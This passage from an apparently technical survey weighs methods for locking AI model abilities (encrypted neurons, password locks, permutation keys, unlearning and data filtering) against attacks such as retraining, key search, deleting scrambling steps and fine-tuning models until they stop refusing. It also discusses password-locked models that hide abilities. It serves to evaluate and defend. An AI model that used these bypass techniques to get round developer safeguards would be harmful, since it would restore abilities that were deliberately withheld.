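Wang, Ma and colleagues also offer a theorem, but it explains less than they claim. They show that zeroing a share α of the weights in each of L layers multiplies the main term in an upper bound on the variance of the model's output by at most (1 − α)^L. With α = 0.05 and 12 layers, this factor is 0.54. Smaller outputs are also not necessarily worse, because halving all of a classifier's scores leaves its top answer unchanged. The evidence that the lock disables a model is therefore experimental.

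*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the important neurons in the file but protects them with homomorphic encryption, which lets a customer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The customer runs most of the network normally, sends the encrypted neurons' results to the developer for decryption, and uses the decrypted results to finish the calculation. The software selects the neurons to encrypt one at a time, each time adding the one that best combines high accuracy for authorised users with low accuracy for everyone else.

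When Ren and colleagues encrypted only a few neurons in a small classifier of handwritten digits, it processed 5,000 images in 190 seconds, compared with 5,647 seconds when they encrypted the whole network.

### Retraining around the gap

Bai and colleagues measured accuracy on models that nobody had tried to repair. Ren and colleagues attacked their own lock by resetting the encrypted weights and then retraining the whole network on 100 to 1,000 labelled images. They also trained networks from scratch on the same numbers of images, to see how well an attacker could do without the file.

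The table gives their results for 1,000 images. For traffic signs and everyday objects, the lighter lock encrypts half of the neurons in the network's first two convolutional layers, and the heavier lock encrypts three quarters. For digits and letters, the lighter lock encrypts three neurons and the heavier lock encrypts six.

| Images | Lock | With authorisation | Without it, before attack | After retraining | New network |
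|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | Lighter | 99.3% | 89.3% | 90.5% | 91.8% |
| Digits (MNIST) | Heavier | 99.1% | 82.2% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| Letters (EMNIST) | Lighter | 93.0% | 81.4% | 89.8% | 68.5% |
| Letters (EMNIST) | Heavier | 92.9% | 63.8% | 86.1% | 68.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Lighter | 94.3% | 69.0% | 92.7% | 91.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | Heavier | 94.3% | 38.0% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
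| Objects (CIFAR-10) | Lighter | 90.8% | 55.9% | 83.6% | 49.9% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | Heavier | 90.5% | 24.9% | 58.2% | 49.9% |

A locked model's accuracy before an attack is a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. The lighter CIFAR-10 lock seems to lower an unauthorised user's accuracy by about 35 percentage points, but the attacker recovers most of that loss with 1,000 images, or 2% of the original training set. For digits, the heavier lock leaves the model less accurate than the lighter one does at first, but more accurate once the attacker has retrained it.

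The networks trained from scratch show how much the locked file helps the attacker. With 1,000 traffic-sign images, the file protected by the heavier lock gives no advantage, since a new network does slightly better. With only 100 images, the retrained network reaches 68.7% and the new one 27.6%, so an attacker with little data gains a great deal from the weights that PrivDNN leaves readable.

Ren and colleagues consider their lock "relatively resilient" because the last few points of accuracy are the hardest to get and the most valuable. That is reasonable if the developer mainly fears losing sales, but less reassuring if the fear is misuse, since a model that is a few points less accurate is almost as dangerous.

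Wang, Ma and colleagues also tested an attacker who retrains the model with up to 20% of the relevant training data. Accuracy recovered to at most 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes), compared with 92.60% for authorised users, 26.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.26%, and 6.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.88%.

These numbers look excellent for AdaLoc, but they are hard to interpret without a network trained from scratch for comparison. A fifth of CIFAR-10's training set is 10,000 images, and Ren and colleagues' new network reached 49.9% with a tenth as many. The two teams used different networks, and a very deep one like AdaLoc's ResNet-152 may be harder to train on little data. Still, an attacker can always discard the locked file and train a different network, so 26.6% is unlikely to be the best result possible with 10,000 images and may reflect the choice of attack more than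 the strength of the lock.

Another experiment by Wang, Ma and colleagues suggests that further training can do far more damage to the lock. They locked a ResNet-152 with CoreLocker and fine-tuned the locked model on new datasets. Accuracy without the key rose to 80.07% on CIFAR-10 and 76.26% on CIFAR-100. They present this as a problem with routine updates, which AdaLoc solves by training only the withheld neurons. But an attacker can train every weight in the file, and can find the withheld ones by looking for zeros.

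None of these retraining tests used a language model that writes text, so the developer in the example can't use them to estimate how much data an attacker would need to restore Code. They do suggest that a good test would retrain the locked model on increasing amounts of data and compare it each time with a model trained without the file.

### Searching for the key

Some locks scramble the weights in a way that a fairly short key can undo. An attacker may be able to find the key, or something close to it, by trying values and checking whether the model improves. This requires a way to tell good outputs from bad ones.

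In an oracle-guided attack, the attacker can query a working copy of the model and adjust its guess at the key until its own copy gives similar outputs. The working copy might be a hosted version, or a licensed machine that the attacker can use but not open. An oracle-less attacker has no working copy and must rely on data whose correct answers it already knows. The fourth party could be in either position, depending on whether the developer also runs the model as a public service.

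Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, designed their lock with both attacks in mind. LLA ties a language model to a chip that contains a secret key. In one of the model's feed-forward layers, it rearranges the output weights so that the neurons' values must arrive in a secret order. If W stands for the original output weights and K for the reordering, the file contains KᵀW and the licensed chip supplies K:

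K · (KᵀW) = W

LLA reorders the values of some neurons, so a machine without the key sends them to the wrong weights. It chooses neurons connected to outliers, the few unusually large values that disproportionately affect a language model's output. It also mixes the chosen neurons' values together before reordering them, because otherwise an attacker could put a few critical neurons back in place and ignore the rest.

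Li and colleagues attacked four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters each. Their most effective attack was oracle-guided. It treated the unknown order as a table of numbers and adjusted them to bring the locked model's outputs closer to the oracle's, using gradients, which measure how a small change in each number would affect the match. The oracle-less version used ordinary text instead of the oracle's outputs and was less effective.

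The attack returned at most 86% of the protected neurons to their original positions when there were 256 of them, and at most 38% when there were 8,192. An older kind of lock, which flips the signs of neurons' values instead of reordering the neurons, was much weaker, and the attacker recovered the entire key for one of the models.

Li and colleagues conclude that an attacker cannot restore the original model, but the share of neurons in the right place doesn't measure what the model can do. An attacker who restores 86% of 256 neurons has about 220 correct, and the resulting model might be quite usable. Li and colleagues also measured performance after the attacks, which varied between models and got worse as the key got longer. Each attack ran for at most two hours on a workstation with one graphics processor, which is not much for someone trying to steal a valuable model.

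Instead of searching for the key, an attacker can also retrain the locked model or replace the locked part. Li and colleagues argue that training a model with the wrong key can cost more than training from scratch, but they give no measurements. In Ren and colleagues' much smaller networks, retraining from the locked file beat training from scratch in six of the eight comparisons in the table. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power could replace the whole locked block through distillation, which means training a replacement to imitate the original.

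KeyObf hides scaling factors instead of an order. It multiplies one layer's weights and biases by a number α between 0.1 and 0.4, and a later "coupling" layer has to multiply by 1/α to undo this. The file contains only part of the correction:

1/α = r_emb · r_key

If α is 0.2, the correction is 5. If the key factor r_key is 20, the embedded factor r_emb in the file is 0.25. Without the key, the coupling layer multiplies by 0.25 instead of 5. Authorised users receive the key factors in an encrypted credential, which the software checks before running the model.

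When Song and colleagues disabled this check, a version of KeyObf without key factors worked normally, but the full version produced invalid output. They then simulated an attacker searching for the key factors of ResNet56, an image classifier. The attacker had 100 labelled images, no working copy of the model and 2,000 attempts, and used an evolutionary search, which keeps the better guesses and varies them. They counted a trial as successful if the model regained at least 90% of its original accuracy.

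With ten factors, all three trials succeeded, and average accuracy reached 68.2%. With 22 factors, one trial in three succeeded. With 44, none did, although average accuracy was still 52.6%, which would be good enough for some attackers. With the full 352 factors, average accuracy was 1.9%.

An attacker with white-box access can improve on this search by using gradients to adjust all 352 factors at once, much as ordinary training adjusts millions of weights. Song and colleagues did not test this, but Li and colleagues found gradients consistently more effective than evolutionary search against LLA.

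Judging by KeyObf's equations, an attacker may also be able to search for far fewer numbers. Each channel in a coupling layer has its own key factor, but all the channels in that layer share the same α, so they all need the same total correction. Where KeyObf has inserted a separate coupling layer, an attacker who finds it can overwrite the embedded factors and multiply every channel by a single unknown number. With ten such layers, the attacker has to find ten numbers instead of 352, and the evolutionary search found ten every time. Song and colleagues do not discuss this attack. KeyObf would slow it down by renaming the model's operations and adding dummy layers, but in their tests an analysis tool still extracted 48.9% of the weights from the running model.

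A working copy also helps an attacker who retrains the model instead of searching. Ren and colleagues limited their attacker to 1,000 labelled images because they assumed the attacker lacked the developer's training data. But their attacker is a legitimate PrivDNN customer, and the service labels whatever images a customer submits. A customer with 20,000 unlabelled images could have them all labelled and retrain on them. The developer could notice this, since it has to decrypt something for every batch.

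Ren and colleagues point out that a dishonest customer could also abuse that decryption step by sending in the encrypted weights and receiving them back in readable form. IND-CPA security does not cover this attack because it assumes the attacker cannot request decryptions. To prevent it, they pass everything through a secret extra layer before returning it, which lowers accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. SecNeuron avoids this problem because its developer never decrypts anything for a customer. But if the developer also offers the model as a hosted service, the fourth party can train its own model on the answers without opening the file.

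## Deployers authorised for only some tasks

The hospital with a Health key starts from a much better position than the fourth party because it lawfully holds a working language model and can read and change most of the model's weights. It can try to get the Code task by retraining the model to program, without having to decrypt anything.

The hospital may not have much to replace. Blocking one task in SecNeuron removed about 12% of the feed-forward neurons. In OPT-6.7B, that would be roughly 63,000 neurons holding half a billion weights, so the hospital would still have over 90% of the model. How well the protection works depends on how much ability the model loses with those neurons and how much effort it takes to restore it.

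### What SecNeuron's locked models could still do

Wang and colleagues tested two sizes each of the language models OPT, Galactica and Gemma-2, with between 6.7 and 30 billion parameters. Besides Code, Health and Story, they defined an Email task from the messages of the energy company Enron, and a Math task from a dataset that actually contains physics problems.

One set of experiments split a model into two tasks, either Code and Health or Story and Health. For a deployer with the key to one task, accuracy on that task stayed within 2% of the original. On the other task, accuracy either fell by more than 40% or was below 25%. The abstract simplifies these results to accuracy below 25% on unauthorised tasks and accuracy losses within 2% on authorised ones.

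A more demanding experiment divided each of two models into five tasks and tested several sets of permissions. Bold figures are for tasks the deployer was not authorised to use.

| Model | Locked tasks | Health | Email | Code | Math | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | None | 47.21% | 60.74% | 71.71% | 65.76% | 55.89% |
| OPT-6.7B | Health | **25.66%** | 60.57% | 71.41% | 65.54% | 55.42% |
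| OPT-6.7B | Story | 46.70% | 59.58% | 71.12% | 65.82% | **21.93%** |
| OPT-6.7B | Email, Code | 46.28% | **28.88%** | **25.00%** | 62.06% | 55.31% |
| OPT-6.7B | Email, Code, Story | 45.58% | **28.01%** | **24.76%** | 62.23% | **23.50%** |
| Gemma-2-27B | None | 53.99% | 63.03% | 81.99% | 86.35% | 60.08% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Health | **28.45%** | 63.23% | 80.89% | 86.51% | 60.51% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Health, Math | **27.00%** | 60.56% | 78.20% | **47.03%** | 59.25% |
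| Gemma-2-27B | Health, Code | **27.76%** | 59.95% | **50.75%** | 84.95% | 59.41% |
| Gemma-2-27B | Health, Email, Code | **21.64%** | **29.44%** | **36.73%** | 82.69% | 55.95% |

Only four of the 15 bold figures are below 25%. On Gemma-2-27B, the Code score is still 50.75% in one setting, and the Math score is still 47.03% in another. That Code result also does not meet the looser condition, since the score fell from 81.99% by 31 percentage points, or 38% of its original value.

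Accuracy on authorised tasks also falls more than the abstract suggests. In seven of the 25 results, it is more than two points below the full model's. On OPT-6.7B, for example, Math falls from 65.76% to 62.06% when the deployer is not authorised for Email and Code. Wang and colleagues used the same selection threshold, τ, for every task and expect that tuning it would help. But a higher τ for Code would put the hospital's accuracy on Health at greater risk.

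The two results for locked Code on Gemma-2-27B also show that, under the OR rule, an extra permission can weaken the lock on a task the deployer isn't authorised to use. With the Math and Story permissions, the model correctly predicts 36.73% of code tokens. Adding the Email permission raises this to 50.75%, because it opens more neurons, including some that Email may share with Code. Adding Health would open still more neurons.

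A developer therefore has to test Code on a deployer or coalition authorised for every other task. The table includes such a test for Health on both models and for Story on OPT-6.7B, but not for Code.

### Prediction scores and usable abilities

It is hard to say how bad 50.75% is. Many of the tokens in an existing program are easy to predict, such as closing brackets, indentation and variable names that have already appeared. A model could get many of these right and still be unable to write a program. But a working program may differ from the one in the dataset at almost every token, so the score can also understate a model's ability.

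Wang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-27B a prompt that somebody might use to create ransomware. The full model wrote suitable code. With Code locked and Math authorised, the model produced nothing meaningful, although it still predicted more than 35% of code tokens correctly. This suggests that a model scoring in the thirties can be harmless, but the evidence is only one prompt, and a model that scores 50.75% may behave differently. A more convincing test would ask for many programs and run them.

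They also measured accuracy on a collection of malicious code, and it fell from 59% to 15% when they locked Code. This helps if the developer is worried about the hospital, but not if it is worried about the software firm, whose Code permission covers harmful programs as well as useful ones.

To test whether locking a model protects its training data, Wang and colleagues authorised a deployer of OPT-6.7B for the Story task only. An attack that tries to recover personal details from the Enron emails succeeded about 30% of the time on the full model and less than 5% on the locked one. Another attack, which tries to infer whether particular collections of scientific papers were in the training data, did no better than guessing on the locked model.

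These are good results for the models as delivered. But Story alone opens fewer neurons than Story together with other tasks, and neither attack involved retraining the model first. A deployer who trained the model on some of the Enron emails might make it easier to extract the rest.

### Secret weights and denied abilities

Wang and colleagues claim that a deployer who wants to recover an unauthorised task would have to search through 2^128 possible keys. The hospital would need that search only to recover the encrypted weights, but any other weights that let the model write code would do just as well. It can look for those by ordinary training, in which it shows the model examples of programs and adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions.

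It can also train new neurons to replace the missing ones. As with the fourth party, the proof of IND-CPA security does not rule this out.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make a distinction that helps here. A developer may remove information from a model, or may only make it harder to reach. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, which nobody could guess from general knowledge. Let Y be the answer and θ′ the model's weights after the developer has tried to remove it. The answer is gone only if

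I(θ′; Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If it is zero, studying the weights gives no help in choosing between the two years.

SecNeuron's encryption makes the missing neurons useless to someone without the key. But the remaining weights can still hold information about programming, and the scores on locked Code suggest that they hold a good deal. The hospital could train the model to recover the ability from what is left, or teach it to program from scratch if nothing were left. Whether the lock denies the hospital the ability depends on how much training that would take.

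Neither Wang and colleagues nor Pochinkov and Schoots report a relearning attack that would measure this. Pochinkov and Schoots expected pruning to remove an ability more thoroughly than other methods of control, but decided that retraining large models to test this was too expensive.

### How quickly abilities come back

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) retrained pruned models, though small ones. They trained DistilBERT, a model with 66 million parameters, to label the names of people, places and organisations in news text. They then ranked its neurons by how strongly each responded to place names, and set the weights of the top half to zero. The model's F1 score, which is 1 when it finds every name and labels nothing else, fell from 0.937 to 0.034.

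After two passes through the training data, the score was back to 0.915. The ability returned partly in earlier layers, and often in neurons that had responded to related ideas. A lock like SecNeuron could have the same problem, since a neuron that looks unimportant for Code may become important once the hospital starts training.

The result is weaker evidence about how much the pruned model helped. Lo and colleagues originally taught DistilBERT the task in three passes through the same data, so restoring it in two saved only one pass. They also removed a random half of the neurons from another small model, DistilGPT2, and it too regained its full accuracy, in eight passes. With enough data for the task, a damaged network may be able to relearn it even if nothing useful has survived.

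Deeb and Roger designed their experiments to detect information that had survived unlearning. They applied three unlearning methods to Meta's Llama 3 8B to remove a set of facts. They then trained the model on 628 of those facts and tested it on 157 others that could not be inferred from them. Any improvement on the test facts had to come from information still in the weights.

For facts the model had learned in its original training, this recovered at least 88% of the accuracy of a model that had never unlearned them. When Deeb and Roger used invented birthdays, which they had added to the model by fine-tuning, two of the three methods were much more resistant, with recovery below 35%. So a developer who tests a lock on material recently added to a model may overestimate the lock's strength.

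SecNeuron removes neurons, while most unlearning methods only adjust weights, so the abilities it locks may return more slowly. A developer could check this for Health by splitting medical facts in the same way. Deeb and Roger warn that their method does not suit abilities like coding, because practising on one set of programs teaches a model to write others.

Newer unlearning methods have made relearning harder, though often only slightly. *BLADE* (2026) presents a method that removes facts about fictitious authors, but a single training pass over the removed material damaged the results of both this method and a rival. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) describes a model hardened against relearning to deceive. It was deceptive only about 3% of the time after ten training examples, but 88.3% of the time after 25. This result concerns a tendency,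 and a skill such as programming may take longer to restore.

### Keeping the ability out in the first place

A developer can make relearning much slower by intervening during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. They then attacked the model with 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of the missing material, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered model substantially resisted relearning throughout. Safeguards added after training were more than ten times weaker, and further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid some of them.

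O'Brien and colleagues point out that this attack is still not large, since it used about one token for every 1,800 used to train the model. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good data, because somebody who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. The dataset they used, together with its tests, had cost its makers over $200,000.

The hospital would not face that obstacle, because programs are easy to find and the dataset that Wang and colleagues used to define the Code task can be downloaded. This matters because *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that relearning works best when the attacker has the forgotten examples themselves, and much less well with indirect substitutes.

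Filtering also leaves an easier route open, because a user can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could answer questions about the missing topic when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Adding circuit breaking, a form of training that scrambles the model's internal response to a topic, could block this. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who combined further training with passages in the prompt. The hospital could similarly supply manuals and worked examples for a locked Code task, an attack that SecNeuron's tests did not include.

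Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computing power. When they filtered whole documents, the difference was only about 30 times.

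The factor of 7,000 measures how weak the model is before anyone attacks it, not how hard the missing ability is to relearn. When Rathi and Radford trained their models to recover that ability, token filtering was about ten times more robust than a leading unlearning method.

Filtering withholds the ability from everyone, so the developer would again need separate models for the software firm and the hospital.

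Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe a method that might avoid this, although they use it only for permanent removal. Before training, they reserve some neurons and attention heads for a subject. When the model trains on text that a classifier has labelled as belonging to the subject, only the reserved weights change. For text labelled as unrelated, they temporarily set the reserved weights to zero, so the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text can change any weight. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

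Shilov and colleagues used this to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, then measured how many tokens of biology text it took to bring that knowledge back to normal.

| How the biology was removed | Tokens needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (a method called RMU) | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
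| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million |
| Reserved neurons, set to zero after training | 92 million |

By this measure, deleting the reserved neurons left the model with no more usable knowledge of biology than if biology and related subjects had been kept out of its training data. A developer could presumably encrypt these neurons instead, and give the key to customers who had paid for the subject. Nobody in these studies has tried that, and it would have to work for several subjects at once in a much larger model. Reserving the neurons also slowed training on other subjects by 6%.

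### A fair test of a locked task

A developer who says the hospital cannot regain Code should state how much data and computing power they assume the hospital has. Many published tests allow very little. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses 50 documents and at most 500 training steps, and *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses 40 examples and 64 steps. Tests with such low limits are fine for ranking methods against each other, which is all the TRIAGE test is meant to do, but they don't show what a hospital with a few graphics processors and a copy of GitHub could achieve.

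A test also needs a baseline. A network trained from scratch was a reasonable baseline for the image classifiers, but the hospital would not train a language model from scratch, because it can download a public pretrained one.

Let A(M, D, C) be the best result on Code that an attacker can get by training model M with an amount of data D and an amount of computing C. The value of the locked file to the attacker is then

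A(locked model, D, C) − A(public model, D, C)

Suppose the developer's full model solves 80% of a set of programming problems and the best public model of similar size solves 60%. If the hospital can train the locked model to solve 78% but the public one to solve only 63%, the lock has failed to protect most of what the developer was selling. If both reach 63%, the hospital gains nothing from the locked file. The developer should repeat the comparison with larger budgets.

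Solving problems is a better measure here than next-token accuracy. Models divide text into tokens differently, so their token scores are not directly comparable. Comparing the two models also avoids Deeb and Roger's difficulty with testing abilities. Some programs teach a model to write others, but this doesn't matter here because both models learn from the same programs.

The developer has to try seriously to break its own lock. *Distance Is Not Enough* shows that a badly chosen attack can easily make a defence look strong. With one common training method, no model recovered anything, not even a model that had never seen the forgotten material and so had no defence to overcome. Deeb and Roger recovered information from a model designed to resist fine-tuning after trying many training settings. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) records the best accuracy reached at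 any point during the attack, so that an attack that ran too long is not mistaken for one that failed.

The developer could also compare the locked model with a model trained in the same way as its own but without any code. This would show how much programming ability the locked file still contains, which a comparison with a public model cannot do. Training such a model is expensive, so a developer might only do it at a smaller size, as Shilov and colleagues did. The comparison with a public model is more useful for deciding whether to sell the locked model to the hospital.

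### Overlapping tasks and the price of relearning

Restricting a deployer to some tasks is harder when the permitted and forbidden tasks rely on many of the same skills. The hospital's model needs logic, careful reading and some arithmetic for Health, and these also help with Code. A lock that removed these skills would ruin the model for Health, but leaving them in place makes it easier for the hospital to train the model to program.

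Filtering can separate some neighbouring subjects. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine while keeping biology, and their filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams with no noticeable loss on biology questions. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, regard it as an open question whether filtering can separate more closely entangled abilities, such as attacking and defending computer systems. They also note that filtering has worked better for whole scientific fields than for narrow topics.

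Casper and colleagues think that enough training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make this burdensome. A lock that adds a modest cost may still be worthwhile for a developer selling licences, even though a determined customer could defeat it. If a Code licence costs $20,000, the hospital has no reason to spend $50,000 on retraining, which would also breach its contract.

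The same lock is much less useful against someone who wants to write malware and cannot get a licence at any price. The relearning also mostly has to be done only once, because a deployer that has restored Code can pass the repaired model to others, who then need neither the data nor the computing power. To prevent the retraining itself, a developer would have to stop the hospital from reading the unlocked weights, for example by running them inside a TEE.

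## Password locks and permutation keys

SecNeuron's file is useless to anyone without a key. A developer might instead publish a model that everybody can use for ordinary purposes and lock only some of its abilities. The fourth party could then lawfully use the model to draft letters, while only the hospital could get medical advice from it. Such a model is harder to protect, because people without a key receive a complete working model that they can study and train further.

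The protection also depends on where the developer puts the key. The key can be a password in the prompt, a secret in the software that runs the model, or a hidden rearrangement of the weights. Someone who runs a downloaded model controls its prompts and software, so a key in either place protects a hosted model much better than a downloaded one.

### A password in the prompt

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide abilities behind a password. Their aim was not to design a product but to find out whether further training would reveal an ability that a model does not show when prompted. The question matters to developers, who test models for dangerous abilities before release.

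To lock a model, they collected a strong and a weak answer to each prompt x, the weak ones from a much smaller model. They then trained the model on both:

- password + x + password → strong answer
- x → weak answer

On programming tasks, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate the poor code of a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt contained the password. The locked model still had the ability to program well.

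Greenblatt and colleagues easily removed that rule by training the locked models on good answers to prompts without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions on general knowledge took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one-letter answer carries little information.

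Giving each subject its own password did not help much. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked programming and mathematics with different passwords, training on 512 examples from one subject usually unlocked the other as well. A software firm with only the programming password could therefore use it to generate good programs, train the model to write them without the password, and probably unlock mathematics too. Examples from a subject that the developer had never locked were much less effective.

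An attacker without good examples can train the model on its own best answers. Greenblatt and colleagues had the locked model write 640 answers per round and trained it on the best 64, for 50 rounds. This recovered most of the programming ability but worked badly for mathematics, where few of the locked model's answers were good enough to reward. A developer could therefore resist this attack by making the public version worse, but that defeats the purpose of publishing a usable model.

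They also tested locks built in from the start of training. In a toy task with 18-million-parameter models, these took two to four times as many examples to undo as locks added afterwards, but the number was still small.

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea to control access. An authorised user puts a key of 10 random tokens in the system prompt. Without the key, the model refuses questions on the restricted subject instead of answering them badly.

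They trained the model with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a medical question with the key, the preferred answer y₁ is a doctor's reply and the rejected answer y₂ is a refusal. Without the key, the two change places. Training reduces this quantity:

−log s(β · [log(f(y₁)/f₀(y₁)) − log(f(y₂)/f₀(y₂))])

Here f is the probability that the model now gives a particular answer, f₀ is the probability that it gave the same answer before this training, β is a constant that limits how far the model drifts, and s converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

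Meta's Llama 3 8B correctly answered or refused in 99.8% of medical tests and in 94.75% of tests in a second experiment, which restricted facts about invented authors. Only 400 of the second experiment's 4,400 test cases called for a refusal, so a model that never refused would still score 90.91%. The published precision and recall imply that Llama 3 8B answered about 43 of those 400 questions without a key, and that a smaller Llama 2 model answered about 69.

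Liu and colleagues tested the lock with 10 wrong keys at each of three lengths, and the models refused every time. The main danger, however, is that a deployer with the weights would train the model to stop refusing, rather than guess among the roughly 2^150 keys possible with a 32,000-token vocabulary. Liu and colleagues did not test this attack, which Greenblatt and colleagues' results suggest would take few examples.

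A password in the prompt makes more sense if the attacker cannot train the model. Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Identity Lock*, consider a company that has fine-tuned a model on somebody else's service and then leaks the credential for its account. The thief can send prompts but cannot reach the weights. The model refuses to help unless the prompt begins with a wake phrase such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", which acts as a second password. (A phrase built around the model's name is easier to guess than 10 random tokens.)

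### A secret in the software

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, adds a second barrier to the password. Just before a language model chooses the next token, it has a list of numbers called a hidden state, which its output layer converts into a score for every possible token. K-OTG scrambles the hidden state by multiplying it by a matrix:

T = P · S · H₁ · H₂ · … · H_k

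P reorders the numbers, S flips some of their signs, and each H reflects the list in a random direction. Their product, T, is orthonormal, so it preserves lengths and angles and is easy to reverse. For an authorised user, the software also applies the inverse, T⁻¹, which cancels T. The software uses a secret on the server to compute a new T for every request.

Khan trains the model to answer normally when a prompt contains the right key and to return a "block" marker when it does not. General use, programming and mathematics have separate keys. In normal service, the software returns the marker for an unauthorised request without running the model.

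Khan's tests were small, with about 20 examples for most measures. In Llama 3.2 3B, each key unlocked its own role on at least 93% of prompts and another role on at most 8%. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 31 with a key and 1.25 million without one. The scrambling slowed the model by about 40%.

Khan calls this access control, not cryptographic secrecy, and assumes that attackers can neither learn the server's secret nor bypass the scrambling step. Those assumptions are reasonable for a company running its own server. But when the server runs on the hospital's machine, the hospital can read the secret, change the check that decides who is authorised, or edit the program so that every request counts as authorised.

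The hospital can bypass the scrambling without the secret by deleting the steps that apply T and T⁻¹. These steps cancel for an authorised user, so the output layer receives the same hidden state as it would with no scrambling. Putting the secret in a TEE would not prevent the bypass, because the weights are never scrambled.

After that, only the trained behaviour of printing the block marker remains, which is a password lock. Khan creates this behaviour with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If the developer ships the additional weights separately, the hospital can leave them out and run the original model, though the hospital loses anything else the model learned through them.

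A developer can avoid the first weakness by training the model to depend on the secret. In *SpanKey*, Yan (2026) does this by multiplying numbers inside the network by 1 + γ · tanh(k) during training, where k is a random mixture of a few secret vectors and γ sets the strength of the change. The network learns to work with any mixture of those vectors and to fail otherwise, so deleting the multiplication step breaks the model. GPT-2, a small language model, had a perplexity of 14.8 with the key and 42,263 without it.

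But an attacker may find it easy to repair a model that fails without its key. One locked classifier of handwritten digits was right 0.9% of the time without the key. Yan replaced its last layer and trained it on 50 labelled images, which raised its accuracy to 97.9%. A new network trained on the same images reached 64.8%. The earlier layers could still recognise digits, and the attacker did not need to know the secret. Yan makes no cryptographic claims for SpanKey and describes this attack as the most realistic threat to it.

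### A secret arrangement of the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes Tiered Language Models, which use the same weights in two arrangements. The downloaded file contains the public arrangement, and the key is a list of weights to swap to get the private one.

Each swap exchanges two neurons, or two attention heads (the units that make up attention layers), which must come from different layers. Swapping neurons within a layer would have no effect, because the layer adds up their outputs and the order doesn't change the total. But a neuron that moves to another layer receives different inputs and adds its output at a different point in the calculation.

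The swaps involve about 5% of the model's parameters. El Feghali and colleagues trained two models, and for the smaller one, which has 180 million parameters, they list 878 neuron swaps and two attention swaps. They calculate that this model's key would take less than 6 KB if encoded efficiently. The key contains no weights, unlike the trained adapters that locks such as Locket use.

Swapping the parameters of a finished model mostly damages it. El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the parameters of Qwen3-8B, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore train both arrangements of the parameters together from the beginning, on ordinary public text.

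Let S be the weights that the key moves and R be all the others. Training runs the text through both arrangements and measures their losses, L_pub and L_key, which are lower when the model predicts the text better. It then adjusts the weights using the gradients of these losses:

- for S, it uses the gradient of L_key only
- for R, it uses ½ · gradient of L_pub + ½ · gradient of L_key

The public arrangement also contains the weights in S, but training reduces L_pub only by changing R, so the public arrangement comes to depend less on S. This matters in the next stage, when the developer changes S to add a private ability.

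In that stage, the developer freezes R and trains S on private data in the keyed arrangement. Because the public arrangement shares those weights, the training objective includes a penalty for disturbing it:

L = L_private + 0.1 · KL(public before ‖ public after)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the public arrangement's predictions have moved since the end of the first stage. It is zero if they have not changed.

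Running both arrangements at every step doubles the computation in the first stage. El Feghali and colleagues found that running the keyed arrangement at every twentieth step worked nearly as well and added about 5% to the computation. The public arrangement of their smaller model needed about 6% more training steps to match an ordinary model.

They tested three kinds of private ability:

| Private ability | Model | Result with the key | Result without it |
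|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 650 million parameters | Predictions of Spanish steadily improve and English stays stable | No improvement in Spanish |
| Following instructions | 650 million parameters | Win rate rises from about 50% to over 85% | Win rate falls to about 15% |
| Facts about 400 invented people | 180 million parameters | Recalls every fact | Recalls none |

These results show a clear separation in normal use. The two win rates for instruction following add up to about 100%, which suggests that the judge, another language model, compared the two arrangements with each other. If so, the win rates show that the key made the model better at following instructions, but not whether it follows them well.

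El Feghali and colleagues also built a three-tier version of the smaller model with three separate keys. They added German, then Turkish, then Spanish, with penalties for disturbing the public model and the languages already added. The loss on public text varied by less than 0.005 throughout, while the difference between their two model sizes was about 0.34. The tiers are cumulative, so a user at the third tier applies all three keys and gets all three languages. This suits levels of clearance better than separate customers such as the hospital and the publisher.

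### Looking for the permutation

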